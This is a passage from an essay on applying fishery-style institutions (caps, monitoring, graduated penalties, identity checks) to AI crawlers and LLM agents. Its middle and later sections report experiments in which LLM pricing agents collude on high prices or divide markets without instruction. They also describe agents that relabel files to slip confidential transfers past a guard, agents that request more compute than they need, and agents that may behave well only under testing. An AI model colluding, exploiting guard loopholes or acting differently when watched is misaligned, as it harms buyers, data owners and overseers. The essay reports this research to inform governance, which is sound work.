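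This approach is weakest against the companies that publishers depend on most. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and Google supplies about 88% of the visits that sites get from search engines and other referrers. In July 2026 Cloudflare planned to block all three crawlers from sites that had chosen to block training, which would have removed those sites from Google's search results. Cloudflare had dropped the plan by September, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. Site owners can still block the three crawlers completely, but they can now also let them in and publish a request not to train on the pages. Microsoft plans to honor such requests from early 2027. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training, while under 1% block search.

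With payment per crawl, the server answers a crawler's request with a price, and the crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. Cloudflare processes the payments. In the earlier example, an AI company that returns one visitor per 1,000 pages would have to pay about 0.2 cents a page to be worth as much to the site as a search engine. But a price keeps out researchers who can't pay, even though their copies would cost the publisher almost nothing.

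Cloudflare has tested this system since July 2025. After a year it began moving toward paying publishers when their work appears in an answer, because the number of pages a crawler takes is a poor measure of their value. The new measure is fairer but harder to check, because a site can count the crawler's requests but can't see which pages an AI company used in its answers. NOAA had a similar problem with fish that crews threw overboard.

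Large publishers can also negotiate on their own. The Wall Street Journal now bans all bots except about 60 listed ones, including three from OpenAI. Its parent company has a licensing deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million, and its chief executive has threatened to sue AI companies that won't pay. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers ban all bots by default.

Small sites can't bargain like this. Suppose 10,000 sites are each worth $50 a year to an AI company, and negotiating a contract costs $2,000. No site would get a contract on its own, but together they could sell one license for $500,000. Songwriters have long collected royalties through groups that work this way, and the RSL Collective, a nonprofit launched in 2025, offers to do the same for websites. A license binds only the companies that sign it. Publishers have to show in court that any other company needed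 their permission.

The courts haven't settled what agents may do. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a preliminary order that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. The agent worked inside customers' own accounts and didn't announce that it was an AI.

Chowdhury's terms.txt, proposed in September 2026, would combine several of these ideas without relying on a company like Cloudflare. The site publishes a file that allows, prices or forbids each use of each group of pages. In the proposal's example, a search engine can read the articles for free, a training crawler pays 0.2 cents per request, and an archive pays nothing. An exchange then works as follows:

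1. The crawler signs a request that names its operator and its purpose.
2. The site's server checks the signature and looks up the terms for that purpose.
3. If there is a price, the server asks for payment before it sends the page.
4. The server sends a signed receipt with the page and records it in a log that is hard to alter.

A site could then admit an archive while blocking a training crawler, which would help with the problem blocking causes for researchers. In Chowdhury's tests, the checks added less than a millisecond per request. But terms.txt is still one researcher's prototype, so there is no evidence on whether sites or AI companies would adopt it.

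A crawler could also lie about its purpose. The receipts would help a publisher show that the crawler had broken a promise, but they can't record what happened to the text after it left the server. A scraper that poses as a person can still read any public page. A site could require signatures for every page, but that would also shut out ordinary readers.

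## Markets run by LLM sellers: when restraint becomes collusion

When users of a lake limit their catch, the people who buy the fish gain too. In the earlier example, users who held back caught 600 tons over a year, but when one user took too much in the first month, the lake was empty after 180 tons had been caught. Most goods don't regrow like fish, so if their sellers agree to produce less, buyers get less now and nothing extra later.

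Suppose a product's price is 100 minus the total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If two sellers compete, each choosing its most profitable output given what the other makes, they make 30 units each, or 60 in total. If they form a cartel and act as one seller, they make 45 in total. Buyers' surplus in the table is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid.

| | Output | Price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' surplus |
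|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Cartel | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 |

The sellers gain 225 from the cartel, and buyers lose about 788.

Cartel members are tempted to cheat, just as fishers are. If one seller keeps to 22.5 units while the other makes 33.75, the second seller earns about 1,139 instead of the 1,012.5 it would earn by also making 22.5. But if both then make 30 for two rounds, the seller that cheated loses more than it gained. Monitoring and penalties can therefore sustain a cartel just as they can sustain a catch limit. The contracts that helped agents cooperate in Tewolde and colleagues' study could also sustain a cartel.

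### High prices without instructions

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran the first experiment on price collusion between LLM agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each received both firms' past prices, its own sales and profit, and instructions to maximize long-run profit. Nobody told them to collude, and they couldn't communicate.

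A unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower prices sell more charged 1.69 on average. Agents whose prompt told them not to undermine profitability charged even more, sometimes above the monopoly price. When the researchers repeated the test with the second prompt in February 2026, using GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79.

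The agents set high prices partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price was about 0.04 higher.

Agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two firms choose how much to make of two products. One firm could make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. Under competition, both firms would sell both products at about 63. If each sold only the product it made more cheaply, the most profitable price would be 70. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms split the market completely, and buyers' surplus was 27% lower than under competition.

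Collusion becomes harder with more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 22% above the competitive level with two LLM sellers and 36% with three, but 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing an LLM with an older kind of learning program also prevented lasting coordination.

The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, which normally pushes prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every period could still keep prices high. Prices fell toward cost when agents saw summaries of their own past profits and updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods. A regulator who examines only the model and the prompt could therefore misjudge what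 an agent will do.

All of these results come from simulations, but firms are starting to use the technology. Fish and colleagues mention that several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

### Would the sellers punish a price cut?

High prices don't prove that sellers are enforcing a cartel. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for enforcement by copying a simulated market partway through a run. They forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, then compared its rival's behavior in the copy and the original.

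Only one of the nine prompted LLM setups tested in pricing, GPT-5.2, punished the price cut. It matched cuts almost exactly, though just two of its eight runs had reached cartel-like prices. Other models seemed to follow habits. Multiplying all prices and costs by ten shouldn't change how competitive a market is, but it moved Qwen3-8B's prices from far above the monopoly level to about that level.

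Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did. This may be punishment, but Tran and Yu calculate that a seller concerned only with its current profit would also lower its price, by 29–44% of the rival's cut. Lin and colleagues' agents never returned to a market they had left, perhaps because they feared retaliation or perhaps out of habit.

The remedy depends on why prices are high. If the sellers are charging high prices out of habit, a new seller can undercut them and keep the extra profit, but if they punish price cuts, undercutting may not be profitable. Buyers are worse off either way, so a regulator who finds no punishment still has a problem, though competition may fix it.

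### The Cournot experiment of January 2026

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of stopping LLM sellers from dividing up a market. They used Lin and colleagues' game, a version of Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. The sellers were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two. Each of the six pairings played 15 games under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 games per condition.

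In the first condition, the agents had instructions to maximize long-run profit and no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt also prohibited coordinating output, leaving products to a competitor, and restricting output to raise prices. It warned that the firms might be monitored, but nothing happened to violators.

The third condition used a published rule graph, which is a map of the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm could go from good standing to a warning, then a fine, then suspension, and it could later regain good standing. One program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as both firms changing output together or one dominating a product. A second program imposed the penalties. It could take only the steps in the published rules and recorded each one in a permanent log.

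Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for several rounds. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits that reduced their fines. Every round, each agent saw its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

The researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialization. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, so it is 0.5 for two equal sellers and 1 for a single seller. Specialization is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. The researchers compared both measures with the competitive level and combined them into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

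With costs of 40 and 50, the lower-cost producer would make about 64% of a product's sales under competition, and concentration would be 0.54. If the sellers divide the market completely, so that each product has only one seller, concentration rises to 1. That is 86% higher and counts as severe.

| Average over 90 games | No governance | Written ban | Rule graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion score (0–4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
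| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialization above competitive level (more specialized firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The rule graph lowered the score for all six pairings. The written ban lowered Grok-4 Fast's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference through incentives. As with misreported catches, collusion stops being profitable when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. In the one-product example, colluding raises each seller's profit by 112.5 a round. A 35% fine would cost a seller about 354, so colluding would lose money if the chance of a fine were above 32%. The written ban carried no penalty and didn't reduce the gain.

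The enforcement programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. They acted in 81 of the 90 games, so the published rules alone were usually not enough to make the agents comply.

But the penalties may not explain the whole improvement. Agents under the rule graph also received regular feedback and instructions to diversify across products, while agents under the written ban received no feedback on whether they were complying. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

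The score also doesn't include prices. The enforcement program monitored concentration and specialization, the same things the score measures, so agents could improve their scores while restricting total output. Some specialization is useful, because each firm makes one product more cheaply. The results show that enforcement reduced market division, but they are weaker evidence that buyers were better off.

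Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices in Fish and colleagues' market with DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, agents with the more collusive prompt averaged 0.57. A warning about monitoring lowered this to 0.24, and profit deductions that grew with overcharging lowered it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that priced randomly around the old competitive level pushed the agents' prices below the new market's competitive level. With only seven runs per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the results also suggest that penalties work better than warnings.

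### What the law lets fishers do together

Fishers who agree to limit their catch could save a fish stock, raise prices for buyers, or both. Since 1934, US law has partly exempted fishers' associations from antitrust law. In a letter published by the Department of Justice, one association explained that fishers previously had to bargain separately with a few large processors.

Under the U.S. Code (2014), members of a fishing association may catch, process and sell fish together. The association must operate for their mutual benefit, and it must either give each member one vote regardless of investment or limit dividends to 8% a year. At least half of the fish it handles, by value, must come from members. If the association restrains trade so much that prices are "unduly enhanced", the Secretary of Commerce can order it to stop.

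*Cooperatives in US fisheries* (Kitts and Edwards, 2003) explains that members of a fishing cooperative may agree on minimum prices, which would be illegal in most industries. But they may not fix prices with competitors outside the cooperative or force outsiders to follow their prices. In a 1941 case, a sardine association in Monterey had used its contracts with canneries to keep a non-member from selling his fish, and the court ruled for him.

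A conservation motive doesn't excuse coercion either. In a 1939 case, a fishers' union on the Pacific coast had threatened to stop supplying canneries that bought from anyone else. It argued that it wanted to protect the fish. The judge praised the motive but ruled against the union.

Antitrust law is more lenient when the government has already set the total catch. In 2000, the owners of 18 boats that fished for Alaskan pollock wanted to divide their group's quota to end the race to fish. The Department of Justice (2000) said it did not intend to challenge them, because the agreement would not reduce the supply of fish. Slower fishing might even increase the usable food from the same catch. The department's approval did not cover agreements among processors on marketing.

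A catch limit doesn't fully protect buyers, since a few companies that own most of the quota could leave some unused to raise prices. Kitts and Edwards write that a cooperative like the pollock group would invite antitrust scrutiny if it did this. They are less sure how courts would treat an association that both catches and markets fish, because catching less from a depleted stock now can mean more fish for buyers later.

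LLM sellers that divide an ordinary product market have no such defense, because no public body has set the total output and there is no stock that would recover if they produced less.

### Bots that crowd out other buyers

Automated traders can also harm a market by being too active. A large volume of orders or offers can congest a trading system and slow it for everyone. It can also use up a limited supply before other buyers have a chance, much like a race to fish.

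New York's attorney general reported in 2016 that in December 2014 a ticket broker had bought 1,012 tickets to a single U2 concert in one minute, although the seller had advertised a limit of four per customer. Buying that many within the limit would have taken 253 customers. By the end of the day, this broker and another had more than 15,000 tickets for the band's North American tour.

Such brokers used ordinary bots, but LLM agents could exploit the same weakness. A limit per customer fails if one buyer can pose as hundreds, just as a limit per internet address fails against a crawler with many addresses. An effective purchase limit would have helped ordinary buyers, unlike a cartel's output limit. In December 2016 Congress made it illegal to use bots to get around ticket limits, but the Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the law only in 2021.

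## How AI agents differ from fishers

Fishery institutions deal with people who each have one identity, usually own a boat and expect to fish again next year. AI agents differ from fishers in ways that make some of these institutions easier to run and others much harder.

### One operator, many agents

A fisher who wants a second boat has to buy one, but an operator can start another thousand agents in minutes. This weakens every rule that counts users, such as an equal share, a vote or a limit on tickets per customer. Catch shares are less vulnerable, because someone with 2% of the cap gains nothing by dividing it among ten agents. But whoever hands out the shares still has to know which agents belong to the same principal. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or almost 90 agents per person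 (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government).

A platform can try to make extra identities expensive, for example by requiring a phone number for each account. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show why this may cost an attacker much less than the platform expects. If a phone number costs K and can verify m accounts, and each account has other costs of c, then g accounts cost

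K⌈g/m⌉ + gc

where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up, the number of phone numbers needed. Suppose a number costs $5 and verifies five accounts, and other costs are $1 an account. A hundred accounts then cost $200, while a platform that assumed one number per account would expect $600. With published prices, Maleki and colleagues found that this assumption overstates the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. A strict enough limit on sharing numbers removes the discount, and an honest user with one account pays no more than before.

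The more direct remedy is to give rights to a verified principal and require every agent to show which principal it acts for. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, want agents to identify their purpose and the principal who authorized them. Checking that a user is human isn't enough, because one human can run any number of agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct entities. Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but Reid and colleagues note that no widely trusted body issues them. Verification would also have to identify a company's owners. Otherwise a firm could multiply its quota by creating subsidiaries, much as Icelandic fishing companies could own large stakes in one another without exceeding the quota limit.

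### Complete records, but only on one platform

Watching fishing boats is expensive, and even British Columbia's camera audits review only a sample of the hauls. A company that runs a platform can log every request at little cost. The chance of detecting overuse is then close to 1, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter it. Individual quotas, which New England struggled to enforce because it couldn't count the catch, should be easy to enforce on a single platform.

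But a log is only useful if it records the right thing. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes an agent handling a confidential file that it was not allowed to send to another company without approval. One automated guard checked the file's current permission, which the agent could change by relabeling or reformatting the file. In 96 runs designed to expose this weakness, the guard let 22 forbidden transfers through, 18 of them by one model, DeepSeek V3.2. Nobody had told the agents to look for a loophole. A guard that checked the file's original restriction let none through. Carlos Rafael similarly got cod past regulators by recording it under a different name.

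Records are much weaker across platforms. Reid and colleagues note that each organization's logs and identity checks normally stay within that organization. Suppose five providers each allow an operator 1,000 requests an hour, and the operator sends 900 to each. No provider sees a violation, although the total is 4,500. A common cap would require the providers to share records that identify each principal in the same way, just as New England's captains and dealers both had to report which boat had landed the fish.

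### Penalties that reach the principal

Fishers remember a fine and lose money when they pay it, but an AI agent may not remember past penalties and may have no property to lose. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a proposal for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, concludes that a platform can't rely on such an agent to learn from punishment and has to restrict its access instead. The proposal includes graduated sanctions, but its simulation never triggered them, so they remain untested.

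Agents can respond to penalties they know about, as the sellers in the Cournot experiment seem to have done. But if the operator replaces an agent with a fresh copy, the copy won't know about the earlier fines unless someone tells it.

Blocking a forbidden action works without any memory and need not waste the agent's work. In Abdullah X's main experiment, the guard that checked original restrictions blocked an attempt in 51 of 384 runs, and in 44 of those the agent then finished its task by a permitted route. But if blocked attempts carry no penalty, the agent can keep trying. If a guard misses one attempt in 1,000, an agent that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

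Repeated attempts therefore need to carry a penalty for the principal. Törnberg (2026) argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that identifiable people or organizations have to be accountable, because operators can copy or replace their agents. Ostrom's small first penalty also has a new use here, because an agent may interpret its instructions in a way its principal never intended. A warning lets the principal correct the agent before anyone pays a large fine.

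Some owners will try to avoid the fine by denying responsibility for their agents, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among the main threats to agent identity systems. Tradable quota helps because a regulator can confiscate it from an owner who won't pay. A platform without tradable quota could require a deposit, but a deposit large enough to deter cheating may be more than small honest users can afford.

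### Copies that choose alike

Fishers differ in skill, debts and habits, so they rarely all do the same thing at once. Agents that run on the same model often do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads every day. If n of the 50 take a road, the trip takes

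20 + 80n/50 minutes

An even split between the two roads gives everyone a 60-minute trip. When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the tip came with a warning that many drivers would see it and switch to that road, about 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few did, even after 100 rounds.

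Groups of people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split between the two roads. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but they didn't converge on the other one. The GPT model didn't fully converge either when it reasoned before answering, so the size of the effect depends on the model and its settings.

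Public information is an important tool in fisheries, where a report of crowded grounds can send some boats elsewhere. When agents are similar, the same message can send all of them elsewhere. Sending them different messages may work better. In groups of 20 agents, warning five lowered the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. Agents that weren't warned saw only the previous day's travel times. A platform could also assign times or shares so that agents don't have to guess what the others will do.

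Similarity helps agents coordinate once they have some way to tell themselves apart. Yuan and colleagues labeled five copies of a model A0 to A4 and told them to use the labels and the situation to work out how to divide the task without talking. Across GovSim's three scenarios, the resource lasted an average of 10.2 months out of 12, compared with 3.2 months when agents reasoned without this method. When agents were asked to predict one another's actions instead, it lasted only 3.9 months. An agent that expected the others to take a lot had a reason to take a lot first.

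The successful instructions also told agents to divide a resource into separate shares when one agent's use leaves less for the others, so part of the gain may come from this advice. Still, the result suggests that equal shares may be easier to establish among copies of one model than among fishers, who have different histories to defend.

Easy agreement is less helpful when a group has to decide how large the cap should be. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tested prompts that described the agents' relationships. In GovSim, groups with friendly or trusting ties generally preserved the fish better than groups with hostile or distrustful ones. They also did better than groups told nothing about their relationships, but only with some models. When agents debated factual questions, however, fully positive ties usually made their final answers less accurate.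 A group of friendly copies might unanimously approve a cap as mistaken as the one for northern cod. Co-management among agents needs an independent measurement of the resource, because a vote by similar agents adds little information.

### A day's supply gone in an hour

If 2,000 agents share a daily pool of a million requests and each sends ten a minute, the pool is empty after 50 minutes. Iceland sets its cod cap once a year, and the divers of Puerto Peñasco could settle problems at their next meeting, but a council of people can't respond quickly enough to stop the agents from emptying the pool.

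Agents could hold meetings in seconds, but speed doesn't ensure that they pass the rules they need. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the fishery agents kept voting down expulsions they had drafted themselves. It is better for people to agree on a formula in advance and for a program to apply it. Iceland already uses a formula to set its cod cap, and a platform could recalculate a cap every second.

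Reid and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers that first slow agents down and then pause the whole system as use rises. They want to hide the trigger levels so that agents can't exploit them. Secret limits conflict with Ostrom's finding that in lasting institutions, users can usually help change the rules, which is hard if they don't know what the rules are.

Abdullah X had four agents request parts of a pool of 100 computing units. No agent could get more than 30, but only some knew this limit. Among self-interested agents that needed less than 30, knowing the limit raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from none to seven out of 256. Among agents told to maximize the group's welfare, the number rose from two to 16. A short instruction to ask only for what the task needed eliminated these requests in both cases. Publishing a simple cap therefore seems to do little harm, though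 the experiment did not test circuit breakers.

### Rules or trained restraint?

Developers can train AI agents to restrain themselves, whereas fishery regulators cannot change what fishers want. But *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for its own results, made initially cooperative models exploit others. Agents trained with a method that accounts for how other agents learn earned more together and still resisted exploitation by greedy ones.

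That study used two-player games, in which an agent can stop cooperating with a cheat without hurting anyone else. On a lake with five users, anyone who retaliates by catching more fish also hurts the three who did nothing wrong, so the method might not work as well there.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on training. In a companion paper to their market experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue for putting institutions first, because developers can't be sure which goal an agent has learned. They cite an agent trained on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right. Similarly, an agent that seems to have learned restraint may have learned something that only looked like restraint in training. Monitoring and penalties can make good behavior worthwhile whatever the agent's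 goal is.

Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues emphasize in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that even well-meaning agents can produce bad results together. For example, when GPT-4.1 Mini agents shared the pool without a cap in Abdullah X's computing experiment, telling them to maximize everyone's welfare instead of their own lowered efficiency from 99.7% to 82.5%. Some of them took responsibility for the whole group's needs and requested far more than their own tasks required. A hidden cap raised efficiency to 95.8%. This happened with one older model, and Abdullah X noticed it only after the main analysis, so the result needs repeating.

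Competition also makes restraint difficult. Reid and colleagues argue that an organization whose agents hold back will quickly lose out to others whose agents don't. Tewolde and colleagues also doubt that attempts to make models more prosocial will keep working under real incentives. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* claims only that such training can help when developers and users choose it. They have less reason to do so when restraint costs them money.

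The best counterargument is that no set of rules can cover everything. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove that if contracts can't distinguish all the situations that matter, some welfare is lost under any common set of rules. They propose adding prosocial agents, which give weight to others' welfare as well as their own.

For example, suppose an agent sends one request a day, and each request is worth $1 to it. On one day in ten the server is overloaded, and the request costs other users $3. If agents can see when this happens but the rule can't depend on it, the rule must either allow requests every day or ban them every day. Allowing them gives an average net benefit of $0.70 a day, and banning them gives nothing. If requests are allowed, an agent that values a dollar lost by others at more than 33 cents will hold back on the bad days, which raises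 the average to $0.90 a day.

Supporters of institutions can reply that the platform should measure the server's condition and charge more on bad days. That would fix this example, but only by measuring what the rule had missed. Fisheries have the same problem when crews discard fish unobserved. A captain's own attitude matters there because the rules can't be enforced.

The experiments don't settle the dispute. In Abdullah X's file-sharing test, detailed written instructions and the guard that checked original restrictions both resulted in no violations in 384 runs. Agents given the instructions didn't attempt violations, whereas the guard had to block attempts. Yet a written ban barely reduced collusion in the Cournot experiment. One likely reason is that obeying lost an agent only one point in the file-sharing test, where asking for approval earned 9 points and the forbidden route earned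 10. Both experiments tested instructions rather than training, so they are only indirect evidence about trained restraint.

Regulators could also test agents' dispositions before allowing them to use a shared resource. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* recommends studying which properties of agents lead to good outcomes and using the results in design and regulation. But an agent may behave well in a test and differently afterward. Enforcement is therefore safer where cheating is profitable and easy to measure. Trained restraint is most valuable where regulators can't write rules that separate harmful use from harmless use.

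### Who can impose a cap?

The owner of a platform can set a cap without anyone's agreement, as Anthropic did with its weekly limits. Reid and colleagues distinguish such platforms from marketplaces where several organizations accept common rules, and from the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A marketplace can expel members who break its rules, but on the open internet a cap binds only those who accept it.

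US law gives individual platforms considerable power over outsiders. Pattison and colleagues describe how websites can ban automated access in their terms of service and sue those who get around technical barriers. In 2000 a court ordered an auction-comparison company to stop crawling eBay, although its crawler generated only about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic.

Pattison and colleagues think platforms now have too much discretion. They argue that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent, and that any restriction should address a specific harm and go no further than necessary. Their concern is reasonable, because a platform may gain by excluding agents that help customers compare prices or switch to a competitor. A fisheries agency may set a bad cap, but it doesn't usually compete with the boats it regulates.

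A platform's cap also applies only to its own service, so an operator who reaches the limit at one provider can move the work to another. Separate caps therefore protect each company's servers but not an electricity grid that they all use. Providers cannot limit one another, and an agreement among them to restrict output could violate antitrust law. A government could impose a common cap on the providers in its territory, but governments would face the same problem as in the mackerel dispute, where each country could limit only its own boats.
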